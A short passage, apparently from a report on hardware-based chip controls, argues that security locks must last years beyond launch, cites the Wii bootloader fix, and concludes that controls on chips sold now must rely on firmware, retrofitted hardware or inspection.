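Chips sold later get less protection, because a break found on the first units usually works on later ones too. If a chip is bought two years after launch and used for five, its lock must last seven years from launch. The manufacturer can correct the design, but that takes time. Nintendo needed a year to fix the Wii's bootloader in new consoles, and a flaw found shortly before a new generation of chips goes on sale may already be in that generation's silicon.

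Chips bought at the end of 2026 and used for three to five years will go out of use between 2029 and 2031. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037 at the earliest. Any control on the chips sold now will therefore have to rely on firmware, retrofitted hardware or inspection.
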